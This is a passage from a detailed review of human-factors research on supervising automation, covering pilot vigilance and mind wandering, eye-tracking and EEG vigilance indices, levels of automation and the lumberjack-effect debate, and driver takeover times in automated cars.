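Casner and Schooler (2015, *Vigilance impossible*) tested whether mind wandering leads to misses by giving 16 airline pilots a monitoring job they do on every flight. One pilot flies while the other watches and calls out as the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude. Each pilot had nine callouts to make over three stretches averaging 16.5 minutes. The pilots missed 25 percent of the callouts, and only one pilot made all nine.

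Pilots missed callouts most often when they were busy with something else. They made 42 percent of the callouts that came due while they were talking or working the equipment, compared with 82 percent when they were free. But because they were free most of the time, 20 of the 35 misses happened with no visible distraction, and removing every interruption would not have prevented those.

Pilots reported unrelated thoughts in 36 percent of their answers. How these thoughts related to missed callouts depended on the phase of flight. On the approach, air traffic control assigns altitudes one at a time, which gives the monitoring pilot breaks in between, and pilots' minds mostly wandered after they had safely made a callout. During the arrival, each altitude follows directly on the last, leaving no such breaks. Pilots' minds still wandered, and this was associated with missed callouts. Casner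 and Schooler conclude that pilots time their mind wandering to fit the breaks when they can.

This doesn't prove that daydreaming caused the misses. Pilots' answers predicted whether they had made a callout only when given after it was due, up to two minutes later. Earlier answers didn't predict this, possibly because the question itself reminded pilots of the job. Boredom or fatigue might also have caused both the daydreaming and the misses.

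If complacency frees people to think about other things, more reliable automation should increase mind wandering. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018), in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, tested this with 16 volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory. The volunteers watched an autopilot steer a drone around obstacles, clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre, and ordered an emergency descent if the drone was about to hit something. The autopilot chose the wrong side in 27 of 67 encounters (40 percent) on one day and in 5 of 67 (7 percent) on another. About every two minutes, the volunteers answered a questionnaire on a second screen about where their attention had been.

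The volunteers trusted the more reliable autopilot more, rating it 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9, and found it slightly less demanding to supervise, but their minds did not wander significantly more. Unrelated thoughts increased with time on both days, from 30 percent of reports in the first ten minutes to 47 percent in the last ten. Gouraud and colleagues acknowledge that an hour with a new autopilot that still fails in one encounter out of fourteen may be too little to make anyone complacent. With 16 people, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is evidence against a simple explanation in which reliability increases trust and trust leads to daydreaming, at least in beginners.

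It also shows that people can daydream often and still catch most failures. The volunteers caught about 87 percent of the less reliable autopilot's errors and 92 percent of the more reliable one's. (The published text gives these figures under the opposite headings, but only the less reliable autopilot made enough errors for the average volunteer to catch 23.) Three of the more reliable autopilot's five errors came in the last twelve encounters, when unrelated thoughts were most frequent. However, the task made failures easier to catch. An orange circle marked the threatening obstacle, and the volunteers had no other tasks and had to click twice in every encounter, which kept returning their attention to the screen.

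### Detecting drift from the eyes and brain

Asking people what they are thinking interrupts them, and it only works if they notice and admit that their minds have wandered. A signal from the eyes or brain would avoid both problems, and could in principle be used to warn a supervisor before anything went wrong.

Gouraud and colleagues recorded the volunteers' eyes for the ten seconds before each questionnaire. When people reported unrelated thoughts, their pupils averaged 3.75 millimetres across, compared with 3.93 when they were focused, and they blinked slightly more often, 0.11 times a second instead of 0.08. There was no reliable difference in how often their eyes jumped or how long they rested on one spot. The averages are consistent with people taking in less from the screen, but they can't be used to tell whether someone is focused at a given moment, because pupil size varied between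 measurements by several times the difference between the two states.

Eye measures are hard to interpret partly because drifting off and growing tired may both change them. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, designed a task to separate the two. Twelve volunteers watched four flight settings on a simplified display for about 90 minutes, with a short break halfway. Whenever the autopilot made a large change to a setting, they had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous large change. The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues assumed that long waits would make people disengage and that their vigilance would fall as the session went on.

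After longer waits, people moved their eyes less often and looked at each spot for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and each look became shorter. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, though this result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for differences between people. The effects of longer waits and of time in the session differ enough to suggest two separate processes.

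It is less clear how those processes affect performance. Responses were slower after long waits, but the fitted slope implies a difference of only about a quarter of a second between the shortest and longest waits. Responses did not slow over the 90 minutes, and if anything became slightly faster. The volunteers' eyes showed signs of tiredness without any measured loss of performance. Ficarella and colleagues left out the trials in which a volunteer gave no answer, so these results cannot show whether people missed more changes as they tired or waited.

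Ficarella and colleagues used the eye data to predict whether a volunteer's next response would be slow or fast. Their predictions were right at most 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two eye-tracking experiments also found different signs of drifting attention. Gouraud and colleagues found more blinking during unrelated thoughts and no change in eye movements, whereas Ficarella and colleagues found slightly less blinking and fewer eye movements after long waits. A device based on one set of results would give wrong readings for people who behaved like those in the other experiment.

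Brain recordings appear to do much better. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) first tested 13 students, who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared. The students slowed down over ten minutes, while scalp electrodes picked up changes in alpha waves towards the back of the head and in faster rhythms at the front. The researchers used these signals to build an index of vigilance. They calculated a similar index for ten professional air traffic controllers supervising simulated traffic from Munich airport, with automation doing most of the work. This second index distinguished high vigilance from low with up to 84 percent accuracy.

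That figure depends on how "high" and "low" vigilance were defined. To train the index for the controllers, Sebastiani and colleagues labelled the first five minutes of a 15-minute run as high vigilance and the last five as low. They did not check whether the controllers had missed anything in the last five minutes. They also asked the controllers two questions about the traffic during the first five minutes and none afterwards. The index may reflect sleepiness, but it may also reflect brain activity associated with starting a session or answering questions. In the students, whose performance was measured, the index had a correlation of −0.24 with reaction time, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variation.

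The 56 and 84 percent figures don't measure how well anyone can identify an out-of-the-loop state, because neither group of researchers tested whether people had stopped following the situation. A fair test would stop the simulation when the signal indicated drift and ask SAGAT-style questions, or introduce a failure at that moment and see who caught it.

Even if the index really were 84 percent accurate, it would be hard to use as a warning. Suppose a controller is out of the loop 10 percent of the time, and the index is right 84 percent of the time in either state. In 1,000 checks it would give 84 correct warnings and 144 false ones, so almost two in three warnings would be false. At 56 percent accuracy, seven in eight warnings would be false. Averaging over longer periods would help if the errors were independent, but a person who blinks a lot will keep triggering the same mistake. Researchers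 have nevertheless used brain signals to change the level of automation during a task.

### Are these effects an artefact of dull tasks?

Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that experimenters largely create the vigilance decrement by making people look for meaningless signals on displays that nobody would choose to watch. In his view, they then treat the resulting decline as a fact about human attention. If he is right, experiments in which people watch a pointer on a blank dial reveal little about a pilot who knows the aircraft, cares about the outcome and has other things to do.

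Casner and Schooler's results for the monitoring pilots support part of this. The pilots were no worse at the third callout of a flight segment than at the first. The segments lasted only 16.5 minutes, but laboratory decrements often appear within the first 15. The most likely reason for the difference is that the pilots never watched for more than a few minutes without interruption, since at any given moment about one in five was talking to someone or working the equipment. Casner and Schooler point to studies of lifeguards and prison guards, whose other duties also interrupted their watching.

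Performance on a dull task also does not always decline. Ficarella and colleagues' task was about as meaningless as Mackworth's, but their volunteers responded as quickly at the end of 90 minutes as at the start. The break and the frequent need to respond may have prevented a decline.

Trained people also monitor poorly, which limits the objection. Experienced airline pilots, who knew that an experimenter was sitting behind them, missed a quarter of the callouts in a procedure that airlines introduced because crews had flown into the ground. The Atlanta controllers overlooked aircraft that were about to come too close. Gouraud and colleagues cite another study in which controllers who only monitored traffic were slower to answer questions about it, and remembered less of it as the traffic grew heavier. Experience and motivation did not prevent these lapses. However, the evidence from trained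 staff does not show a clear fall in detection over a watch. A brain index did fall over 45 minutes among the controllers in Munich's simulated airspace, but the researchers had trained the index to tell the early part of the session from the late part, so a fall was to be expected.

Hancock's argument is also weaker for jobs that resemble the experiments. If the decline comes from making people watch something tedious that rarely needs them, a designer who automates most of a job can cause the same decline at work. Mackworth designed his clock test to reproduce a failure already seen among radar operators.

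Laboratory tasks also differ from supervisory work in that their signals are rare only compared with the non-signals around them. This probably makes people look better at monitoring than they are.

| Setting | Length of watch | Events needing a response, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 2 hours | 24 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, less reliable automation | 30 minutes | 42 |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, more reliable automation | 30 minutes | 12 |
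| Casner and Schooler, altitude callouts | 16.5 minutes | about 11 |
| Gouraud and colleagues, less reliable autopilot | 50 minutes | about 32 |
| Gouraud and colleagues, more reliable autopilot | 50 minutes | about 6 |
| Ficarella and colleagues | 90 minutes | about 100 |
| The water treatment plant | 8 months | less than 0.0002 |

Some experiments on supervision involve little waiting. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored a self-driving car and a drone, and each trial reached its hazard zone after about ten seconds. The results are therefore relevant to display design but not to vigilance.

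Participants in all these experiments knew that something would happen soon because they had been asked to watch. Each failure they saw also showed them that the system could fail. The plant operator has had neither cue for eight months, and no laboratory can keep a participant waiting that long.

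## Experiments that vary how much is automated

The controller at the water treatment plant both chooses the valve setting and moves the valve. Its designers could have automated less, for example by having it recommend a setting and letting the operator move the valve. The operator would have had more to do on every shift, and might have been better prepared when the level sensor stuck. Researchers test this idea by giving people different shares of the same task and then making the automation fail.

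In 1995, Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and varied how much control people kept. After the expert system failed, slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive information processing most likely caused this loss.

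These experiments give stronger evidence that control and awareness are linked than for why they are linked, since people would also have scored lower on awareness if they had simply looked at less of the information.

### Stages, levels and degrees

"More automation" can mean several things. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided what a machine can do for a person into four stages, and at each stage it can do a little or a lot. The plant could have had any of these:

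| Stage | A little automation | A lot of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The screen shows every meter | The screen shows only the meters that have changed unusually |
| Analysing information | The screen plots inflow against outflow | The screen warns that the tank will overflow at 3:30 |
| Choosing an action | The controller lists possible valve settings | The controller picks one setting |
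| Carrying out the action | The valve moves when the operator presses a button | The valve moves without the operator |

Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, gives the example of a cockpit collision-avoidance display that can show all nearby aircraft or only the most threatening one. The display can then suggest two options, climbing or turning left, or it can order the pilot to climb.

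The degree of automation combines stages and levels. One system has a higher degree than another if it does more at some stage, or covers a later stage, and does no less anywhere else. This definition ranks systems without measuring the gaps between them, so it can't show that one system is twice as automated as another. It also can't rank some pairs. For example, a screen that forecasts the overflow but suggests nothing does more analysis than one that plots two flows and lists valve settings, but it does less to select an action.

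Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, describe airlines that had defined cockpit automation as a single scale of levels. Several dropped the scale because pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight computer separately, in different combinations.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, had a similar experience with data from a 1998 simulator experiment, in which process experts had classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they tried to confirm the classification by measuring how often and for how long automatic devices acted. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any classification. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the concept of level of automation to a whole plant, but less so for an experimenter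 who builds two versions of one tool.

### Ten ways to share one task

Kaber and Endsley compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer in one experiment. Thirty students watched boxes of different colours and sizes move at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. They earned points for eliminating a box and lost points if it reached the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. The four functions to be divided were monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it.

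| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
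| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The students completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to work by hand for one minute. The other two trials each had three SAGAT freezes.

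The best arrangement depended on the measure. Students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they made the plan and the computer helped carry it out. They let the most boxes reach the centre under manual control, and the fewest under the rigid system and automated decision making.

After a failure, students took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes if they had been using batch processing or automated decision making. Both methods let them queue boxes for the computer to process. Kaber and Endsley think the students were concentrating on boxes further down the queue and missed what was happening on the screen.

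Batch processing therefore helped in normal operation but hurt after a failure. In the fuller report of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber conclude more generally that people gain most when a computer carries out their decisions, but only while the computer works, and that taking people out of that part of the task makes recovery harder. Endsley and Kaber also found that people and computers generating options together did worse than either alone.

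Awareness scores differed between levels only on questions about what the situation meant. Students answered these best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10, where the computer made or shared the selection, and worse under manual control. This does not fit the idea that people understand less when they do less. Students may have been too busy dealing with boxes to keep track of them, so handing over a decision would have freed some attention for the screen.

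The experiment also provides little evidence about unexpected failures, because a student who has to take over three times in ten minutes soon learns to expect it. The interruption lasted only a minute, so the results cover only the first moments of recovery.

In the 2021 slides, Wickens describes an experiment with a simulated robotic arm in which the failure was much more of a surprise. People moved the arm past hazards to a target in one of three ways, either steering by hand, steering by hand with an orange line showing the correct path, or watching an autopilot follow the line. They practised for several hours with automation that never erred, then completed six more trials without a failure. On the seventh trial, the system had the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table, and the hazard warning also failed.

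While the automation worked, the autopilot gave the best speed and accuracy, and the line alone was better than steering unaided. When the coordinates were wrong, people supervising the autopilot did worst, while people following the line by hand did only slightly worse than those with no automation. The line automates only analysis, whereas the autopilot also chooses and makes the movements, so this result suggests that designers can keep much of the benefit of automation by automating only the analysis. But, as in Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment, each person supplied only one result.

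### Pooling eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. They were testing the idea that more automation improves performance while the automation works and worsens it when the automation fails. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls.

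Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control lowest, and ranked them again by results. Conditions that did not differ significantly received tied ranks. They then measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is

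τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

An experiment with three conditions has three pairs of conditions to compare. If the more automated condition performs better in every pair, τ is 3/3 = 1. If it performs better in two pairs and worse in one, τ is 1/3, and if it performs worse in all three, τ is −1. A correction allows for ties. For example, if the most automated condition outperforms the other two, which tie, τ is 0.82.

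In Endsley and Kiris's study, the rank correlation (tau) with degree of automation was −.837 for both manual performance after the failure and situation awareness. Five conditions give that value when three of them tie and every other pair is in the predicted order. Performance and awareness therefore seem to have fallen in steps, with three of the conditions indistinguishable, rather than worsening with each increase in automation. Workload showed no relation to degree of automation.

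Averaging tau across experiments gave these results:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 | .001 |
| Manual performance after failure | 9 | −.337 | .031 | .06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | about .05 | .10 |

The published tests were one-tailed, so they tested only for an effect in the predicted direction. The two-tailed values, calculated here from the published test statistics, allow for an effect in either direction. The benefit during routine operation is clear on both tests, while the two drawbacks are borderline. A one-tailed test is hard to justify for awareness, because results from the target task had already shown that awareness can rise with automation.

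A tau of −.337 describes how consistently performance worsened as automation increased, not how much. Every statistically significant difference counts the same regardless of size, and even a large difference counts as a tie if it isn't significant. An experiment with six participants also counts as much as one with sixty. Small experiments miss many real differences, so this method probably pulls the averages towards zero.

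The average for performance after failure also depends on a few experiments. Performance fell as automation increased in five of the nine, showed almost no relation to it in three and rose in one. Apart from Endsley and Kiris's result, the two largest falls came from experiments that Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey, who both co-wrote the meta-analysis, ran with Juliane Reichenbach. The other seven experiments average about −.17. Leaving out the largest falls will always weaken the average, so this is no reason to discard them, but a few new experiments could change the result.

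Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Endsley has since suggested that automation gives people more time to take in information, but that this benefit disappears once they have other tasks. This is plausible but doesn't explain why the results of Endsley's own early experiments differed. Awareness fell with automation among Endsley and Kiris's participants and rose among the students in the target task, although neither group had a second task. The pace of the target task may have mattered more.

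In the meta-analysis, workload tended to fall as automation increased (average tau = −.242). The printed p-value is .056, but the printed test statistic corresponds to a one-tailed value of about .11, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The meta-analysis also recorded workload as rising steeply with automation in the target task, although *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports lower workload when the computer did the selecting. If that entry has the wrong sign, the evidence that automation reduces workload is stronger than the average suggests.

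Onnasch and colleagues proposed that the danger increases sharply when automation goes from analysing information to choosing actions. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the average correlation (tau) between degree of automation and performance was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after failure. The researchers suggest that people who still choose the actions remember the situation better, as the generation effect would predict.

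The −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and those two also produced the large falls above. The researchers also looked for the boundary after seeing the overall results. The robotic-arm experiment supports the boundary, but an autopilot both chooses and carries out the movements, so we can't tell from that experiment which of the two does the harm. In the target task, students performed worse after a failure when they had queued work for the computer to carry out, including under batch processing, where they made every choice themselves.

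*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) also favours leaving the last step to a person. In one condition, a computer located and identified targets, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation. The comparison measured pilots' alertness and did not test how they recovered from a failure.

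### Does the effect hold for professionals?

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that results from people with a few hours' training apply to operators with years of it. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room.

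Eight crews of three used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through the steps of a test. It had four levels of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In each scenario, the crew spent about half an hour testing the reactor's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small valves. One of these valves failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open, so the crew had to close a separate blocking valve. Later, a disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown brought the faulty relief valve back into use.

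Neither performance after the fault nor workload differed significantly between degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to Jamieson and Skraaning's work in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" is degree of automation). Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and stood by their conclusion. In 2024, Endsley supported four of the five objections and added others.

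**The fault was in a valve, while the automated procedure system worked as designed.** According to Wickens and colleagues, a proper test would remove the procedure system or make it give wrong instructions. A working system that helps operators manage faults might well improve their response to a stuck valve.

Endsley rejects this objection, with good reason. The procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew faced a situation that the automation could not handle. At the water treatment plant, too, the controller responded to a false reading as its designers intended. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson use three aviation incidents to argue that researchers define failure too narrowly. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, accepts that the boundary is hard to draw, since it depends on whether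 "the system" includes people and organisations, but doubts that progress requires a classification. The objection does identify a real difference from the meta-analysis, which measured performance after the automation had broken down completely. A null result for a different kind of failure does not contradict the loss found in the meta-analysis.

**The awareness questionnaire measured operators' judgment of what was important, not their knowledge of the plant's state.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Endsley adds that by the end of a scenario, people may have worked out what they did not understand at the time.

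Jamieson and Skraaning reply that freezing the simulation would have disrupted the work, and that the meta-analysis also counted some operator errors as signs of lost awareness. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the ratings capture what operators knew when the valve stuck. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect. The study also found no loss in performance, which remains as evidence against the effect.

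**Crews reported more difficulty working with the system and staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation.** Differences between the conditions accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the first rating and 20 percent in the second. Wickens and colleagues think that the experimenters gave these ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system.

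The ratings can serve as a warning, because experienced operators may notice a loss of control before it affects the outcome. But they cannot replace a measure of performance, because feelings of control can mislead, as they did in the joystick experiment by Ueda and colleagues.

With only eight crews, a moderate loss could easily fail to reach significance. To address this, Jamieson and Skraaning added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect (its statistical power), but they still found no significant difference in response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70).

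This largely answers the objection, but statistical power depends on the size of the effect. An experiment that would almost certainly detect a large loss may still miss a small one that could matter in a nuclear plant.

**The experiment did not measure routine performance.** It therefore cannot show whether more automation brings a benefit in routine work that is lost when the automation fails. It can still test whether more automation worsens performance after a failure, which is the part of the claim that matters for safety. An earlier experiment in a French simulator did include routine work. According to the 2018 slides by Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. But most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone and did not have to use the system.

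Endsley points out that every scenario contained a stuck valve, so after the first one the crews would have expected another. Jamieson and Skraaning had randomised the order of the conditions. They also report that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some found it late and some never did.

Randomising spreads the effects of practice evenly, but participants who have already seen three stuck valves will still expect a fourth. This is a serious limitation, because Wickens expects the greatest harm at the first failure. Much of the evidence on the other side has the same limitation, including the target task, which had three failures every ten minutes.

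These objections reflect a disagreement about what the lumberjack effect means. Jamieson and Skraaning treat it as a universal prediction, which a few careful null results can undermine. Endsley says it means that more automation makes trouble more likely, and that the size of the increase depends on the display, the training and people's other work. This probabilistic version is more believable, but its defenders need to specify in advance when the effect should be small. Otherwise they can explain away any null result by pointing to a good display.

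Other experiments with professionals do not settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning singled out the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students. Only one had supplied a result for manual performance after a failure, and it showed no significant loss. Endsley replies that three of the four show trends in the expected direction. In one, with six participants, people were slower at higher levels of automation when the automation was unreliable (p = .16). In another, with three people in each condition, performance was worse at the highest level (p = .07). In the third, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid (p = .14). None of these trends is convincing alone, but they are a reason not to treat the three experiments as evidence of no effect.

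A more recent experiment, also in Wickens's slides, involved 48 people with experience of air traffic control. They used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After several blocks of good advice, the aid directed one aircraft into the path of another, and performance dropped sharply at that first error despite the participants' experience. The experiment did not include the failure of a less automated aid, so it cannot show whether a higher degree of automation made the drop worse.

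There is therefore reasonable evidence for the lumberjack effect in people new to a task, but nobody has yet tested it well in professionals. A good test would need to compare two degrees of automation, measure routine work, give each crew a single unexpected failure, and include many more than eight crews.

### When more automation loses money

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not mean that less automation is better, because more automation helps with every routine case and does harm only when it fails. Suppose a company's software recommends a decision on each case and a member of staff carries it out. Having the software carry out the decisions as well would save $5 a case. Under either arrangement, the software makes a serious error once in 1,000 cases. Staff catch and correct 80 percent of the errors when they carry out the decisions, but 50 percent when they only supervise.

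The extra automation then adds 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003 uncorrected errors per case. If each one costs C dollars, the company breaks even when

0.0003 × C = 5, so C = $16,667

Over 100,000 cases, the company saves $500,000 and has 30 more uncorrected errors. If each error leads to a $200 refund, the company should automate. If each leads to a $50,000 lawsuit, the 30 errors cost $1.5 million, three times the saving.

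The break-even cost depends heavily on how often the software fails and how much recovery suffers:

| Failure rate | Fall in recovery | Break-even cost of an uncorrected error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 percentage points | $16,667 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percentage points | $50,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 percentage points | $166,667 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 percentage points | $500,000 |

The calculation changes if the more automated arrangement also fails less often, perhaps because staff no longer make slips when carrying out decisions. If it fails once in 2,000 cases, it leaves 0.00025 uncorrected errors per case, compared with 0.0002 under the old arrangement, and the break-even cost of an error rises to $100,000. If it fails once in 2,500 cases, both arrangements leave the same number of errors, and the company saves $5 per case however much an error costs.

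Most companies can estimate the saving and, after enough cases, the failure rate. It is harder to estimate how much worse people become at recovering from failures. The pooled experiments don't give that figure, because tau shows only whether people recovered worse, not how many more failures they missed. A company's own records may not help either, since an error that nobody caught may never appear in them.

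## How quickly people respond to an alarm

An alarm alerts a supervisor to a failure, but the supervisor still has to look up, take the controls and act. Most measurements of how long this takes come from driving simulators, where researchers can safely put many people through the same emergency.

### From the tone to the first deliberate input

In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues timed each step of the response for 32 BMW employees. A simulated car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while the driver did a visual search task on a screen. The experimenters had told drivers that the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked them to take over. After about 14 minutes, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. At the same moment, the car in front swerved aside, revealing a crash in the driver's lane. Half the drivers had 5 seconds before they would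 hit the wreck, and half had 7. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty.

| Average time after the tone | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes reach the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands reach the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate input | 2.1 s | 2.9 s |
| Time then left before the wreck | 2.9 s | 4.1 s |

Gold and colleagues counted steering as deliberate once the driver had turned the wheel 2 degrees, and braking once the driver had pressed the pedal through 10 percent of its travel, because smaller movements only steady the car. Drivers with the longer time budget put their hands on the wheel 0.3 seconds later than the others and began deliberately steering or braking 0.8 seconds later. More than half of the extra delay therefore came after their hands were on the wheel, presumably while they decided what to do.

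Drivers sometimes acted before they had looked around. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports that drivers first looked in a mirror at about 3 seconds on average, later than the average first input. Most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

Thirteen other employees drove the same road manually and encountered the same wreck without a warning tone. In the 5-second version, they acted after 1.2 seconds on average. That average covers only four drivers, after Gold and colleagues excluded one who had reacted before the wreck came into view, so the size of the difference is uncertain. A tone would probably have made the manual drivers even faster.

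The manual drivers also reacted more gently. Peak acceleration, which shows how hard a driver braked or swerved, averaged 2.9 m/s² for manual drivers with 5 seconds and 6.8 for drivers taking over from the automation. With 7 seconds, the averages were 1.8 and 5.7. Drivers who took over with 7 seconds had slightly more time left after their first input than manual drivers with 5, but still braked or swerved about twice as hard. Gold and colleagues conclude that people with less time to take over react faster but less well. Their acceleration data are weaker evidence for this than for the difference between manual drivers and those taking over, because the difference between 6.8 and 5.7 was not significant (p = .42).

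Later experiments with distracted drivers have commonly given them 7 seconds to respond, although drivers given 7 seconds in this experiment still did worse than people driving by hand.

A badly placed takeover message can draw a driver's eyes away from a hazard on the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) tested 30 Volvo employees on public roads around Gothenburg. The participants believed the car was driving itself, but a person in the back seat was driving it with a second set of controls. When a takeover request came, 37 percent of the participants were looking at the road. One second later only 8 percent were, because most had turned to the instrument panel, where a message and a shrinking bar showed how much of their 6 seconds to respond remained. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in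 Real Traffic*, which appears to describe the same drivers, reports that they began 72 percent of their responses by looking at the panel, before moving their hands or feet.

### What makes people faster or slower

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The range is wide partly because the tasks differed greatly. One of the faster averages, 0.87 seconds, came from people who had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, while the slowest came from people watching a 60-second countdown.

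Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each condition in two main ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates one change at a time, and they fitted a model to all 520 averages, which allows for several influences at once. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its baseline case, an urgent situation with an audible request in which the driver has been doing a visual task without holding anything.

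| Change | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s | not included |
| Getting a request, instead of none | −0.58 s | not included |
| Sound, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
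| Vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 s | −0.44 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |

The two methods give the same direction for every effect they both estimate, but not always the same size. The within-study figures for sound, vibration and traffic each come from five or fewer studies, so the model's smaller estimates for sound and vibration may be safer.

Someone holding a phone has to put it down before steering, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that moving the arms takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between drivers who held a tablet and drivers who used a mounted screen, but the study had only 28 usable participants. Tasks that involve listening or thinking had no reliable effect on takeover time, but a driver deep in thought may start steering promptly and still misjudge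 the traffic.

The model predicts takeover time by multiplying a baseline of 2.15 seconds by 1.59 if urgency is low rather than high, and by 1.26 if the driver is holding a device. For a driver holding a phone when urgency is low, it predicts 2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 = 4.3 seconds.

Refining a request seems to help little once it is loud enough to notice. Requests that indicated where the hazard was did not make people respond sooner, although they might help people choose what to do. Age also had no consistent effect, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older people may compensate for their slower reflexes by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks.

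### Simulators and real cars

Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and compared the average of 2.72 seconds with an average of 1.14 seconds that they calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. They warn against applying simulator results directly to the road.

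The type of driver may explain much of that gap. Manufacturers test prototypes with trained staff whose job is to watch for trouble, whereas many simulator participants were reading or playing a game when the request came. Google reported that its professional test drivers took an average of 0.84 seconds to respond over 272 events. The manufacturers' records are therefore weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner using a phone would respond.

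Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017), in *Transition to Manual*, made a closer comparison by giving ordinary drivers the same kind of request in a simulator and on the road. Twenty-six people drove the simulator and 12 others drove a Tesla on British motorways. A recorded voice asked them to resume control when there was no emergency.

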